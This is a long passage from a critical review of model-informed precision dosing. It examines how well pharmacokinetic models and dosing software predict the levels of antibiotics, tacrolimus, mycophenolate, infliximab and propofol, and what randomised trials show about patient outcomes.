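A good forecast of the next assay is only limited evidence that a model's estimates are correct. Clinicians choose whom to test, so researchers should schedule at least some of the assays in advance. A model can also forecast a blood level accurately while misestimating exposure, as with the two combinations of clearance and volume that gave the same level at twelve hours.

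### Results for three drugs

A single assay can make estimates of blood levels of piperacillin, an antibiotic widely used in intensive care, more precise. Greppmair, Pesthy and colleagues (2026), in *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data*, built a model for critically ill women because earlier models, developed mostly in men, had predicted women's levels less accurately. They had 923 samples from 165 women in German intensive care units and set aside a random fifth of the patients for testing. Imprecision was up to 33.4%, just inside their limit of 35%, when the model used only a woman's characteristics and dose, and at most 19.1% when it also used one earlier assay. Bias was small throughout.

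This is close to what the theory predicts. If the assumptions of the vancomycin example held exactly, imprecision would be about 30% before any assay and 18% after one. Even perfect knowledge of the patient's clearance would leave about 13%, because the next reading has its own error. So the piperacillin model probably has little room to improve on this measure.

The women in Greppmair and colleagues' test set came from the same hospitals as the other participants, although the researchers call the set external. They acknowledge that the model needs testing in other cohorts before it is widely used.

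The next assay was much harder to predict for vancomycin in critically ill children than for piperacillin. Pham and colleagues used 568 samples from 110 children in a Vietnamese hospital, and all their methods had a typical error of about 40%. That figure is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors, so the gap with piperacillin is smaller than it looks. Forecasts from two earlier samples were no better than forecasts from one, provided the single sample was not taken at the peak. The error grew by about 3 percentage points for every day between the forecast and the assay. Pham and colleagues conclude that the children's handling of the drug was changing during treatment. A change in kidney function before the next assay would make a second sample less useful.

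The best outside test concerns tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted organ but can damage the kidneys at high levels. In *Mechanism‐informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 4,311 trough levels from 1,624 kidney recipients in Michigan, all from the first week after surgery. Machine learning estimates how much a dose raises each patient's drug level and how fast the drug disappears. A standard pharmacology equation then turns these two estimates into a forecast.

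Yu and colleagues tested the finished models on 164 patients from a Boston hospital, who had 611 measurements, and forecast each trough from the patient's earlier ones:

| Method | Mean absolute error (ng/mL) | Forecasts within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with pharmacology equation | 1.71 | 74.7% |
| Decision trees with pharmacology equation | 1.69 | 75.4% |
| Neural network alone | 1.87 | 74.9% |
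| Decision trees alone | 1.96 | 70.9% |
| Population model with Bayesian forecasting | 2.22 | 64.7% |

The pharmacology equation made no difference in Michigan, but it helped in Boston, where doses and levels were lower. Without it, the neural network did not learn that doubling the dose should double the level. This is better evidence for hybrid models than any of the COVID-19 results, because the equation is well established for this drug and the test used real measurements from another hospital.

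However, the population model may have been a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues took most of its parameters from an earlier publication and had to remove the effect of a gene that strongly influences tacrolimus clearance, because neither hospital had data on it for enough patients. Judging by the printed figures, the levels also varied more in the population model's test (variance 11.4) than in the others (10.1), so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same measurements. I would still expect machine learning to perform better in a fairer comparison, but perhaps by less.

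An error of 1.7 is also sizable for this target range. The Michigan hospital aims for a trough between 8 and 12, so a clinician who aims for 10 has a margin of only 2 on either side.

Few tacrolimus models have been tested this way. In *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation*, Amooei, Biyani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 115 studies, only ten of which had validated a model on outside data. The reviewers rated 86% of the studies at high risk of bias, mostly because researchers did not explain how they had divided the data or which patients they had dropped. Half the studies had 66 patients or fewer.

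Amooei and colleagues also describe a test in Thai kidney recipients in which only 3 of 10 published models were acceptable. In another test, all 17 models predicted levels that were too low for patients who were also taking azole antifungals, which slow the breakdown of tacrolimus. None of the 115 studies used data on whether patients had taken their tablets. If a patient forgets a dose, the measured level will be low, and the software will infer a fast clearance and recommend a higher dose. A patient who then takes every tablet could get far too much tacrolimus.

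### Shrinkage towards the average

In the vancomycin example, the assay alone implied an exposure of 720, but the combined estimate was 670. This pull towards the population's typical value is called shrinkage. It is stronger when the assay is less informative. The table shows the estimate that patients with different true exposures would typically get on 2,000 milligrams a day:

| True exposure | Estimate, assay log-error 0.2 | Estimate, assay log-error 0.4 |
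|---|---|---|
| 250 | 287 | 354 |
| 350 | 376 | 418 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 700 | 654 | 592 |
| 1,000 | 871 | 707 |

With the noisier assay, a patient at 350 and a patient at 700 both appear to be within the target range of 400 to 600. The first is getting too little antibiotic for a serious infection and the second may develop kidney damage, but the estimates give no reason to change either dose. The estimate is exact for a patient at 500, who needs no change, so the errors fall mainly on the patients the test is meant to identify.

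If the population model is right, shrinkage minimizes the average error and stops clinicians from overreacting to a single odd reading, since most patients with an unusual reading from a poor assay are closer to average than the reading suggests. But estimates with a small average error can still miss the patients at the extremes. A second noisy assay would help by raising the typical estimate for the patient at 700 from 592 to 626, which is above the range.

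Shrinkage can also affect one parameter much more than another. Researchers often express it as a percentage, where 0% means the individual estimates vary as much as the patients do and 100% means every patient gets the population average. In the piperacillin model, it was 7% for clearance and 65% for the main volume of distribution. Most of the women were on continuous infusions, and a steady drug level depends on clearance but not on volume. A clinician could reasonably trust the model's clearance estimate for an individual woman, but its volume estimate, which matters for a loading dose, is mostly the population average.

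Pham and colleagues tried to weaken the prior's pull on the estimate by multiplying the second sum in the formula by a number below 1, a method called a flattened prior. With a multiplier of 0.3, the exposure estimate in the worked example would rise from 670 to 702. In the children, ordinary Bayesian forecasts were about 15% too low on average. When a machine-learning model chose the weights separately for each forecast, this fell to 5%, but the overall error fell by only 2 percentage points. Flattening the prior gives the assay more weight, which helps with unusual patients but makes the estimate worse when the assay is wrong.

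Estimates are pulled most strongly toward the middle when no blood level is measured. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for precision dosing of daptomycin*, trained a program on 90,000 simulated drug curves to predict exposure to this antibiotic from a patient's characteristics and dose. They then checked it on 39 real patients with about 25 blood samples each, so the true exposures were known unusually well. In the 19 patients whose blood a machine was filtering, the program correctly classified 6 of 7 middling exposures but only 3 of 6 low ones and 1 of 6 high ones. The population model did no better, and classified none of the 6 high ones correctly. The program classified 15 of the other 20 patients correctly. Its error was 32% lower than that of the best of five population models. Zhang and colleagues stress that it was 60% lower than the five models'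 average, but some of those models were very poor.

### A whole curve from three samples

Mycophenolate, which transplant patients often take with tacrolimus, is harder to monitor because a single level is a poor guide to total exposure. The coated tablets dissolve at unpredictable times, and the bile returns some of the drug to the gut, so the level can peak late or twice. Measuring exposure accurately over a 12-hour dosing interval takes about ten samples. Hospitals therefore use limited sampling, which estimates exposure from three or four samples. Some use Bayesian forecasting, and others use a regression equation, which multiplies each level by a fixed number and adds the results. *Population Pharmacokinetics of Mycophenolic Acid in Renal Transplant Patients* found the two methods about equally accurate, but a regression equation works only if the nurse draws the blood at exactly the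 right times.

*Model-informed AUC-guided monitoring of enteric-coated mycophenolate sodium* (Yuan, Run and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well these shortcuts work. The usual target is an exposure of 30 to 60. In one test of equations that used three samples from the first two hours, the average bias was almost zero because the equations overestimated low exposures and underestimated high ones, and these errors cancelled out. Only 53% to 66% of the estimates were within 25% of the full measurement.

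Another equation for this drug is

$$AUC=35.064+3.784\,C_0+1.002\,C_1+1.192\,C_2$$

where the three levels come from just before the dose and one and two hours after it. Levels cannot be negative, so the estimate can never be below 35. A patient with no mycophenolate in the blood at all would get a result of 35, comfortably inside the target range. The test that supported this equation could not have revealed the flaw, because the lowest true exposure among its patients was 43.

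Low exposures are rare in other tests too. In a study of 71 kidney recipients, only one had an exposure below 30. But patients with low exposures are the ones doctors most want to find. In a group of 66 kidney recipients, the median exposure was 28 in those who had a rejection episode and 40 in those who did not. It was 65 in those with recurrent infections and 37 in those without infections. These differences link low exposure to rejection and high exposure to recurrent infections, but they don't prove that changing the dose would have prevented these complications.

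Sampling for longer makes the estimates more accurate, but the patient has to stay at the clinic all day. In a small test of 18 patients, adding a fourth sample at eight hours and refitting the equation raised the share of estimates within 15% of the full measurement from 50% to 78%. Some attempts produce no usable result. In one hospital, doctors could not interpret 40 of 116 monitoring occasions, mostly because the level before the dose was higher than the levels after it. A study that reports accuracy only for the usable results will make the method look better than it is on the ward.

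The choice of comparison also matters. Yuan and colleagues distinguish between comparing the estimate with a full set of measurements and comparing it with the same model's estimate from more samples. In the second case, if the model is wrong about how the gut absorbs the drug, both estimates may be wrong in the same way and still agree. Yuan and colleagues recommend checking how often the estimate puts patients in the correct class (low, on target or high) and whether it would have led to the right change of dose. Amooei and colleagues found that tacrolimus researchers rarely checked very high or very low levels separately. In such a check, even a perfect model's estimates should fall somewhat below the highest readings, because some of those readings are high partly by chance.

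### From blood to tissue

An accurate blood level may still be a poor guide to the drug level at the site of infection. Suppose the vancomycin level in some tissue is typically half the blood level, and this ratio varies between patients with a log-spread of 0.5 (both figures are invented). For the patient with an estimated blood level of 27.9, the estimated tissue level is 14, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 40. Even if further assays determined the blood level perfectly, the interval would shrink only to about 5 to 37. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ratio, so more blood tests would barely narrow the interval.

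Researchers can learn about the ratio by taking tissue and blood samples at the same moment from a subset of patients. For the lung, doctors can usually do only one lavage per patient. A high ratio in one patient might mean that this patient's lungs take up more of the drug, that the ratio rises some hours after a dose, or that the laboratory misjudged how much the saline had diluted the sample. Doing the lavages at different times after the dose in different patients shows how the typical ratio changes. To separate real differences between patients from measurement error, researchers need a second sample from at least some of them.

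Attempts to do this for vancomycin have not gone well so far. Xu and colleagues describe a model built from both blood levels and tissue levels, measured in the fluid between cells, using 126 samples from eight patients with sepsis. The results were unsatisfactory, partly because tissue levels differed greatly between patients. Nobody has established which tissue level a patient needs. Xu and colleagues advise modellers to keep relying mainly on blood levels for now, which seems sensible as long as nobody presents the result as a tissue level.

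Mycophenolate has to get inside white blood cells, and exposure there also seems only weakly correlated with exposure in plasma. Yuan and colleagues discuss 19 kidney recipients in whom the correlation was 0.43, but with so few patients, the true correlation could be anything from zero to about 0.74.

Laboratories can instead measure the drug's effect. Mycophenolate blocks IMPDH, an enzyme that white blood cells need to multiply, and the enzyme's activity can be measured. In those 19 patients, activity fell as drug levels rose, and it reached its lowest point later when the drug peaked later. In the group of 66, gut symptoms were associated with low enzyme activity but not with plasma exposure, so enzyme activity probably provides some information that the blood level doesn't. It is still unknown whether dosing by enzyme activity would give better results than dosing by plasma exposure.

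### Stand-ins for a missing assay

Enzyme activity is one step closer to the state of the immune system, but it is not the same as "immune activity", which has no agreed assay. Researchers can still check estimates of immune activity indirectly.

One option is to combine several imperfect markers. If three markers all reflect the same hidden state and their errors are unrelated, the correlations between them show how good each one is:

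$$\rho_1^2=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between markers 1 and 2, and *ρ*₁ is the correlation between marker 1 and the hidden state. If *r*₁₂, *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56, then *ρ*₁² is 0.36 and *ρ*₁ is 0.6, even though nobody has measured the state. Researchers could then check whether a model's estimate agrees with the markers as closely as it should.

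The assumption of unrelated errors is hard to meet in intensive care. A bacterial pneumonia raises CRP, the white cell count and several other markers together, so they would all look like excellent measures of the antiviral response. The formula also does not show what the markers have in common, which may just be how ill the patient is. For the COVID-19 model, CRP could not be one of the three markers because it is one of the model's inputs.

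A challenge test avoids some of this by provoking a response. Endocrinologists already test the adrenal glands by injecting a synthetic hormone and measuring how much cortisol the glands release. The interferon-gamma assay for transplant patients does something similar with a blood sample. For a model of immune activity, researchers could measure markers before and after a dose of steroid and see whether the patients with the highest estimates respond as the model predicts. They would need to randomise the timing of the dose, since many patients improve on their own, and use markers that the model had not seen. A successful challenge would show only that the estimate predicts a short-term response in those markers, but that is more relevant to a treatment decision than a good forecast of the next day's CRP.

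For the COVID-19 model, the most convincing option is to measure a narrower state in a subset of patients. Researchers could pick 100 patients at random, store blood samples at fixed times and have a specialist laboratory measure type I interferon. The model's immune variable has no unit, so they would need about half the patients to work out how to convert it into an interferon level and the other half to test the conversion. With 50 test patients, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.75, which would be enough to rule out a useless estimate but not to support a precise treatment threshold. If the model passed, its developers should label the curve "interferon response".

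## Trials of dosing by an estimated drug level

To test whether dosing software helps patients, researchers randomly assign them to doses chosen with the software or to usual doses. They compare target attainment, meaning whether drug exposure falls in the range thought to be effective and safe, and separately compare clinical outcomes such as death or rejection of a transplanted kidney. Patients can only benefit if the software's estimate of their drug level changes the dose, the new dose brings exposure into the target range, and being in that range improves their outcomes.

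### Antibiotics in eight Dutch hospitals

The DOLPHIN trial tested model-informed dosing of ciprofloxacin and of beta-lactams, the family of antibiotics that includes piperacillin. *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients* (Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 388 patients from eight intensive care units. Nurses drew blood when the drug level was at its peak and at its trough, and a laboratory in Rotterdam measured the concentrations. Software combined these measurements with published population models, and the ward received a recommended dose within 12 hours of sampling. The team repeated this on days 3 and 5. Patients in the control group gave blood at the same times, but the laboratory froze their samples and their doctors followed local guidelines.

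| Outcome | Software-guided | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay in intensive care | 10 days | 8 days |
| Died within 28 days | 26.5% | 24.6% |
| On target on day 1, before any advice | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| On target on day 3 | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| On target on day 5 | 60.0% | 50.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. After adjustment for the patients' other illnesses, the ratio of the two groups' lengths of stay was 1.16, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 1.41. Ewoldt and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall from seven days to six, a ratio of 0.86. The interval excludes a benefit of that size, so the length-of-stay result is more informative than a non-significant difference alone.

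The trial provides much less information about survival. The odds ratio for death within 28 days was 1.04, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.66. If 24.6% of patients die with standard dosing, that interval corresponds to a death rate of about 17% to 35% with the software.

Length of stay is hard to interpret because a patient who dies leaves intensive care early. Ewoldt and colleagues also counted how many of the first 28 days each patient spent alive and out of intensive care, scoring deaths as zero. The medians were 16 days with the software and 18 without it, so early deaths in the control group do not explain the result.

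### Why DOLPHIN found no benefit

Most patients' doses did not change. The software team recommended a change for 37.6% of patients after the first sample, 23.1% of those still in the process on day 3 and 13.3% on day 5. If only the first group could benefit, those patients would have had to leave intensive care an average of 2.7 days earlier to shorten the overall average stay by one day. Counting later changes lowers that figure somewhat, but it is still a large effect to expect from a dose adjustment.

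The changes also came late, and doctors consider the first hours of treatment the most important in sepsis. The median first sample was taken 19.6 hours after the first dose, and the advice could take another 12 hours. The median course of antibiotics in the software group lasted only 4.1 days, so up to a third of it could be over before the first adjustment.

A patient's condition could change faster than the model predicted after the dosing advice arrived. Failing kidneys, dialysis and large volumes of fluid all alter drug levels, and the next sample was 48 hours away. One patient received advice to increase the dose on day 1 and was above the target range by day 5 because of a sudden change in kidney function. The protocol also restricted the size of each adjustment and capped the daily dose, which limited how much the team could help patients who cleared the drug very quickly.

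These explanations all concern getting patients into the target range, which DOLPHIN failed to do. Exposure was practically the same in both groups on day 3, so the trial barely tested whether better exposure helps. Its result cannot show that the target was wrong, though there are separate reasons to doubt the target.

The target depends on the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest drug concentration that stops a bacterium growing in the laboratory. Hospitals rarely know the MIC for an individual patient's bacterium in time, so Ewoldt and colleagues cautiously used the highest value expected of a strain without acquired resistance. Many patients classed as below target may therefore have had enough drug for the bacterium they had, in which case a higher dose would not have helped them. Fifty-nine patients had a bacterium naturally resistant to the study drug, so changing the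 drug's dose could not have treated the infection.

Critics of the trial object to including those 59 patients, and excluding them would better test whether exposure matters. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the result with them included, because doctors usually start an antibiotic before they know which bacterium is causing the infection.

The population models may also have been part of the problem. Chai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Achievement of therapeutic antibiotic exposures using Bayesian dosing software*, point out that some of them described the total drug in the blood, whereas the laboratory measured only the unbound drug, which is the part that acts on bacteria. For the two drugs that bind most strongly to proteins, Ewoldt and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the predicted total by each patient's measured unbound fraction. A more basic difficulty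 is that DOLPHIN classed patients as "on target" using a model's prediction of their eventual steady exposure, based on the assays. A poorly fitting model could therefore have led to both a wrong dose and a wrong assessment of whether the patient was on target.

The most likely explanation is that the intervention came too late and was too weak to change exposure much. Whether faster dosing would help is therefore still unknown, but the result is discouraging for hospitals that would run the service the same way. Ewoldt and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend the service in its current form.

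### Doses calculated before any blood test

A second Dutch trial addressed the delay by giving advice from the start of treatment. *Right Dose Right Now* (Roggeveen, Fleuren and colleagues, 2019) describes AutoKinetics, software that predicts drug levels by applying a population model to a patient's electronic record. It could recommend a dose immediately, without an assay. An ethics committee allowed doctors to enrol patients first and seek consent within 48 hours, which avoided much of DOLPHIN's delay.

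*Right dose, right now* (Roggeveen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested software-guided dosing of ceftriaxone, meropenem, ciprofloxacin and vancomycin in patients with severe sepsis at two Amsterdam hospitals. The researchers planned to enrol 336 patients but stopped at 252 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. With the software, 69% of patients on ciprofloxacin reached the trial's exposure threshold within 24 hours, compared with 3% on standard doses. The software did not raise this proportion for the other three drugs. Deaths, length of stay and kidney injury did not differ significantly between the groups.

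The ciprofloxacin result shows that a model can improve exposure without any assay from the patient. But only 3% of patients reached the threshold on the usual dose, so that dose was clearly too low. A hospital might do nearly as well by raising the standard dose and giving less to patients with failing kidneys. The trial had no group on a higher standard dose, so it cannot separate the benefit of personalising the dose from the benefit of raising it.

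The result also depends on the threshold. Both Dutch trials aimed for a ciprofloxacin exposure of at least 125 times the MIC, but Right Dose Right Now counted 75% of that as success. About 40% of DOLPHIN's ciprofloxacin patients met the full target early in treatment, while only 3% of Right Dose Right Now's controls met the lower one. Different assumed MICs probably account for much of this gap. Halving the assumed MIC halves the exposure a patient needs, so patients can move from "underdosed" to "on target" without any change in their drug levels.

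The comparator was stronger for vancomycin because both Amsterdam hospitals already measured vancomycin levels and adjusted doses in all patients, including the controls. For this drug, the trial therefore compared software plus routine assays with routine assays alone.

*Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found 15 studies of dosing software in everyday use, 11 of them on vancomycin. Most of those that assessed target attainment reported an improvement, and some reported less kidney injury. Alghamdi did not formally assess the risk of bias and calls the studies mainly descriptive. They show that hospitals can run the software routinely, but their evidence that it protects kidneys is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

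Chai and colleagues' own study shows why a comparison group matters. They measured how quickly 108 children and adults with sepsis reached the target exposure, then introduced dosing software and repeated the measurement in 48 later patients. The median time was 8.7 hours before the software and 14.3 hours after, not a significant difference. The software could not have changed much overall, because the team used it only for patients who were still off target after 24 hours. Among patients who were off target at that point, the median time was 96 hours before the software and 36.4 hours after.

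The software's advice was usually simple. In 12 of 20 courses it recommended a longer or continuous infusion, often with the same total daily dose. Beta-lactams work best when their level stays above the MIC, so a ward could adopt longer infusions as a general policy without software. Mortality was about 10% in both periods. Chai and colleagues estimate that the software shortened the stay in intensive care by 2.1 days, but they did not adjust for other differences between the two periods. DOLPHIN, a randomised comparison, found no such reduction.

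### Monitored piperacillin and a second look at the data

The German TARGET trial is a better test of whether reaching a target drug level helps, because its doctors did change patients' exposure. It included 249 patients with sepsis at 13 sites, all on a continuous infusion of piperacillin combined with tazobactam. This keeps the drug level fairly steady, so doctors could adjust the dose directly from daily assays without a population model. The controls received a fixed dose.

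Monitoring raised target attainment from 14.6% to 37.3%. The main outcome, the average SOFA score for organ failure, was about 7.9 with monitoring and 8.2 without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). Within 28 days, 21.6% of monitored patients and 25.8% of controls died. The relative risk was 0.8, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.3, which is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm.

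Stefan Hagel, who led the trial, said in the University of Jena's *Therapeutic drug monitoring of antibiotics in sepsis* that the target is difficult to hit even with monitoring because patients with sepsis vary so much. The figure of 37.3% is low partly because the target was strict. Chai and colleagues report that 77% of monitored patients and 65% of controls exceeded the minimum exposure, so many of those who missed the target presumably had more drug than it called for.

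Better exposure is unlikely to explain the whole difference in deaths. Monitoring brought 12 more patients in every 100 above the minimum. For that alone to prevent 4.2 deaths per 100, those 12 patients' risk of death would have had to fall by an average of 35 percentage points, which is more than the risk in the control group. Monitoring might also help by preventing overdoses, but chance probably accounts for much of the difference.

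Ates, Alshanawani and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the impact of therapeutic drug monitoring via machine learning*, reanalysed the records of 248 of the patients and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Hagel was one of the co-authors. They argued that a SOFA score throws away information. A patient with severe failure of one organ and a patient with minor trouble in four can both score 4. Their method keeps more of the detail:

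1. From 199 recorded features, a search algorithm selected 28 that were useful for predicting the SOFA score.
2. Patients' records from days with a SOFA score of 1 served as the reference for a relatively healthy state.
3. For every patient and day, they calculated the distance from that reference.
4. They compared how quickly the two groups moved towards it.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

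$$d=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where *x* is the patient's list of features, *μ* the average list in the reference state and *S* a matrix describing how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more if the feature hardly varies in the reference state.

The two groups started at similar distances from the reference. The monitored group then moved towards it faster, and the gap between the groups was largest between 48 and 72 hours after randomisation. Ates and colleagues write that their analysis "conclusively demonstrated" a favourable effect on recovery.

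Ates and colleagues built the new measure after the trial had ended, when they could choose among many features, reference states and distances. They selected the features for their ability to predict SOFA, on which the trial had shown no significant benefit. In at least some runs, the algorithm also selected piperacillin concentration and infusion rate. If these were among the final 28 features, monitoring would have changed the distance directly, whether or not it improved patients' health.

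One of the supporting tests compares the last SOFA scores of patients who left the study alive within ten days (p = 0.0314). Randomisation does not make these survivors comparable between groups, because monitoring may affect who survives and who leaves early. Another test compares the groups' curves for leaving the study alive and for leaving it dead, and gives maximum gaps of 0.214 and 0.286. These equal 3/14 and 4/14, which suggests that the calculation compared two lists of 14 daily values rather than the patients themselves. If so, chance alone would produce gaps at least that large 92% and 64% of the time, respectively.

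The original trial result deserves far more weight than the reanalysis, because the investigators chose the outcome in advance and compared everyone they had randomised. The reanalysis provides a hypothesis, that monitoring speeds recovery in the first three days. Researchers could test it in new patients after fixing the 28 features and the distance.

### Tacrolimus after a kidney transplant

Dosing software has been more successful at controlling tacrolimus, the transplant drug whose trough levels Yu and colleagues forecast. Hospitals measure blood levels of the drug daily in the first weeks after a transplant, so a new measurement soon corrects a poor estimate.

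University Hospitals Leuven (UZ Leuven) in Belgium built a model into its electronic patient record. Once the day's blood result is ready, the software calculates a dose and sends it to the prescription, where a doctor accepts or rejects it. UZ Leuven's *AI predicts the right medication dosage after a kidney transplant* (2025) reports a randomised trial that compared these doses with doctors' own in 293 new kidney recipients. The two-thirds of patients assigned to the software's recommendations reached the desired drug levels sooner, and their levels fluctuated less. Because doctors followed more than 99% of the recommendations, the trial is a good test of the software's doses but not of doctors' ability to catch its mistakes.

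The improvement is plausible because doctors had often been choosing the wrong dose. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Model-based Medication Dosing Assist for Tacrolimus in Kidney Transplantation*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, describes earlier data from 315 patients at the hospital. On the second day after surgery, doctors had chosen too high a dose for 63% of patients, too low a dose for 23% and the right dose for 14%. They tended to treat each drug level as steady when it was still changing, the same mistake as reading a 24-hour vancomycin level as the final one. A model that accounts for earlier doses and their timing has an obvious advantage here.

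The trial's late registration is some reason for caution, because researchers who register late can choose outcomes after seeing the data. Syfrah (2025), a copy of the registry record, lists May 2021 as the start of the study and June 2025 as the date of first registration. However, UZ Leuven's *MIPD (Model-Informed Precision Dosing) of tacrolimus*, a sheet describing the trial while it was still recruiting, already listed the main outcome as the time to reach three on-target samples within eight days of the transplant. This makes a late switch of the main outcome less of a worry.

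According to its registry entry, the trial was too small to evaluate the software's effect on acute rejection or on the survival of grafts and patients. Kuypers, Annaert and colleagues (2025), who reported the trial in *Electronic Patient File-Embedded Model-Informed Precision Dosing*, call for larger studies of rejection, kidney damage and other toxic effects. The hospital may commercialise the system, which is another reason for other centres to study these outcomes.

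Two smaller trials had similar results. *Transplant Trial Watch* summarises one in which 96 kidney recipients received a first tacrolimus dose based on either body weight or a Bayesian model that included a gene affecting the drug's clearance. More patients in the model group reached the target level, and the group needed fewer dose changes, but clinical outcomes over 90 days did not differ. *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine* tested a different dosing method in 62 people. With that method, drug levels were far outside the target range on 24.2% of days, compared with 38.4% under usual care.

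These hospitals have different target levels. Leuven aimed for a trough of 12 to 15 nanograms per millilitre, the Michigan hospital in Yu and colleagues' study aims for 8 to 12, and the target in the trial of 96 patients was 6 to 10. A patient with a level of 11 would get a higher dose in Leuven, the same dose in Michigan and a lower dose in the 96-patient trial. The ranges apply to different periods after surgery and different drug combinations, but even if software kept every patient within the target range, that would not show which range is best for the patient.

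The trough can also misrepresent total exposure. *Discordance between trough concentration and tacrolimus exposure* describes kidney recipients whose morning trough on the day of the transplant underestimated their exposure over 12 hours. A trough of 6 to 8 ng/mL that day corresponded to an exposure as high as patients had later, at a more stable time. Software that raised the first trough to a standard target could therefore give these patients more tacrolimus than their doctors intended.

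### Infliximab and remission from bowel disease

Trials of infliximab, an antibody that treats Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, can test outcomes more directly because patients take the drug for years and doctors can see within months whether the disease returns. Strik, Löwenberg and colleagues (2021) enrolled 80 people already taking the drug (*Efficacy of dashboard driven dosing of infliximab in inflammatory bowel disease patients*). After a year, 88% of those dosed with Bayesian software had stayed in remission, compared with 64% of those on conventional dosing. This is the most encouraging patient outcome for model-informed dosing described here so far, but a trial this small can easily exaggerate an effect.

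OPTIMIZE, whose protocol appeared in 2022, was designed to test a similar approach in 196 people with Crohn's disease. Its main outcome is remission without steroids or rescue treatment, so its results can help answer the question that the tacrolimus trials leave open. A trial led from Cincinnati was designed to test model-informed infliximab dosing in younger patients.

### Target attainment as a stand-in for recovery

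Researchers often use target attainment as a surrogate, an outcome that stands in for the one patients care about. It is quicker to measure than survival and needs fewer patients. If the surrogate is good, researchers can use a treatment's effect on drug levels to predict its effect on patients.

| Trial | Effect on drug levels | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| DOLPHIN | None clear | No benefit in length of stay; survival uncertain |
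| Right Dose Right Now | Large for ciprofloxacin only | No significant difference |
| Monitored piperacillin | Moderate | No significant difference |
| Leuven tacrolimus | Faster and steadier control | Too small to assess |
| Tacrolimus by Bayesian model, 96 patients | More patients on target | No difference seen |

Drug levels may still matter despite the results in the table, because a trial large enough to detect better levels is usually far too small to detect the resulting change in deaths. Suppose that moving a patient into the piperacillin target range lowered the risk of death by 10 percentage points, which would be a very large effect. Monitoring moved about 23 in every 100 patients into the range, so it would prevent about 2.3 deaths per 100 patients. Starting from a death rate of 25.8%, a trial would need more than 11,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction,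 while the German trial had 249.

Smaller antibiotic trials fit the same pattern. *Pharmacodynamic Thresholds for Beta-Lactam Antibiotics* describes one with 41 patients, in which monitoring raised target attainment from 16% to 58%, and another with 32 patients, in which it raised attainment from 19% to 69%. The first reported no patient outcomes, and the second found no difference in fever or white cell recovery time. The gains were large partly because so few control patients met the target. In DOLPHIN, 60% of controls were already on target, which left less room for improvement.

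Observational studies often look more favourable. *Comparative Impact of an Optimized PK/PD Target Attainment of Piperacillin-Tazobactam vs. Meropenem* links high antibiotic exposure to better recovery of organ function, and *Tacrolimus Exposure is Associated with Acute Rejection in the Early Phase* links tacrolimus exposure to kidney transplant rejection. But a patient's condition also affects the drug level. Antibiotics build up when the kidneys fail, so the sickest patients may reach a target most easily, while patients with healthy kidneys may miss it and still recover. Both effects would make high exposure look less helpful than it is. Adjusting for kidney function reduces this confounding but cannot remove all of it.

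The case for controlling tacrolimus levels is stronger than these trials alone suggest, because doctors know that both very low and very high levels do harm. But it is uncertain how much a patient gains from the software's control of the level compared with an ordinary doctor's. *State of Art of Dose Individualization to Support tacrolimus drug monitoring*, a recent review, lists a lack of conclusive evidence on outcomes among the obstacles to wider use.

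### Propofol pumps and the concentration in the brain

Anaesthetists have relied on estimated drug levels for decades without waiting for this kind of evidence. Their pumps calculate the level of propofol in the blood and often a second level at the "effect site", which stands for the brain. The usual equation is

$$\frac{dC_e}{dt}=k_{e0}\,(C_p-C_e)$$

where *C*<sub>p</sub> is the plasma concentration, *C*<sub>e</sub> the effect-site concentration and *k*<sub>e0</sub> a rate constant. The brain level moves towards the blood level, quickly if *k*<sub>e0</sub> is large and slowly if it is small.

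Anaesthetists do not check *C*<sub>e</sub>, the estimated brain level, against samples of brain tissue. Pharmacologists estimate *k*<sub>e0</sub> from the delay between changes in the blood level and changes in the patient's brain waves. Commonly used values range from about 0.26 to 1.2 per minute. If the plasma level jumps from zero to 4 micrograms per millilitre and stays there, *C*<sub>e</sub> after two minutes is 1.6 with the lower value and 3.6 with the higher one. Two pumps using different values could therefore show very different brain concentrations for patients with identical blood levels.

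Researchers can check the plasma estimate by drawing blood during an operation. The error is typically 20% to 30%, which researchers in the field have long accepted. This is no better than the piperacillin model's 19% after a single assay, and the pump usually runs without an assay.

The randomised evidence for better outcomes is weak here too. Leslie, Clavisi and Hargrove (2008), in *Target-controlled infusion versus manually-controlled infusion of propofol for general anaesthesia or sedation in adults*, reviewed 20 trials with 1,759 patients. Anaesthetists using target-controlled pumps intervened less often but gave somewhat more propofol. The reviewers found no clinically important difference in the quality of anaesthesia or in adverse events. The pumps have mainly proved convenient and acceptably safe, which is enough to justify using them but not to conclude that knowing the estimated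 level improves recovery.

An anaesthetist can work with an inaccurate estimate because the patient's response shows when to adjust the dose. Suppose the real level is always 70% of the displayed one. When the display reads 4, the real level is 2.8. If that is too low, the patient may stir or their heart rate may climb, so the anaesthetist raises the target to 5.7, which brings the real level to about 4. The display is still wrong, but raising the target reliably deepens the anaesthesia.

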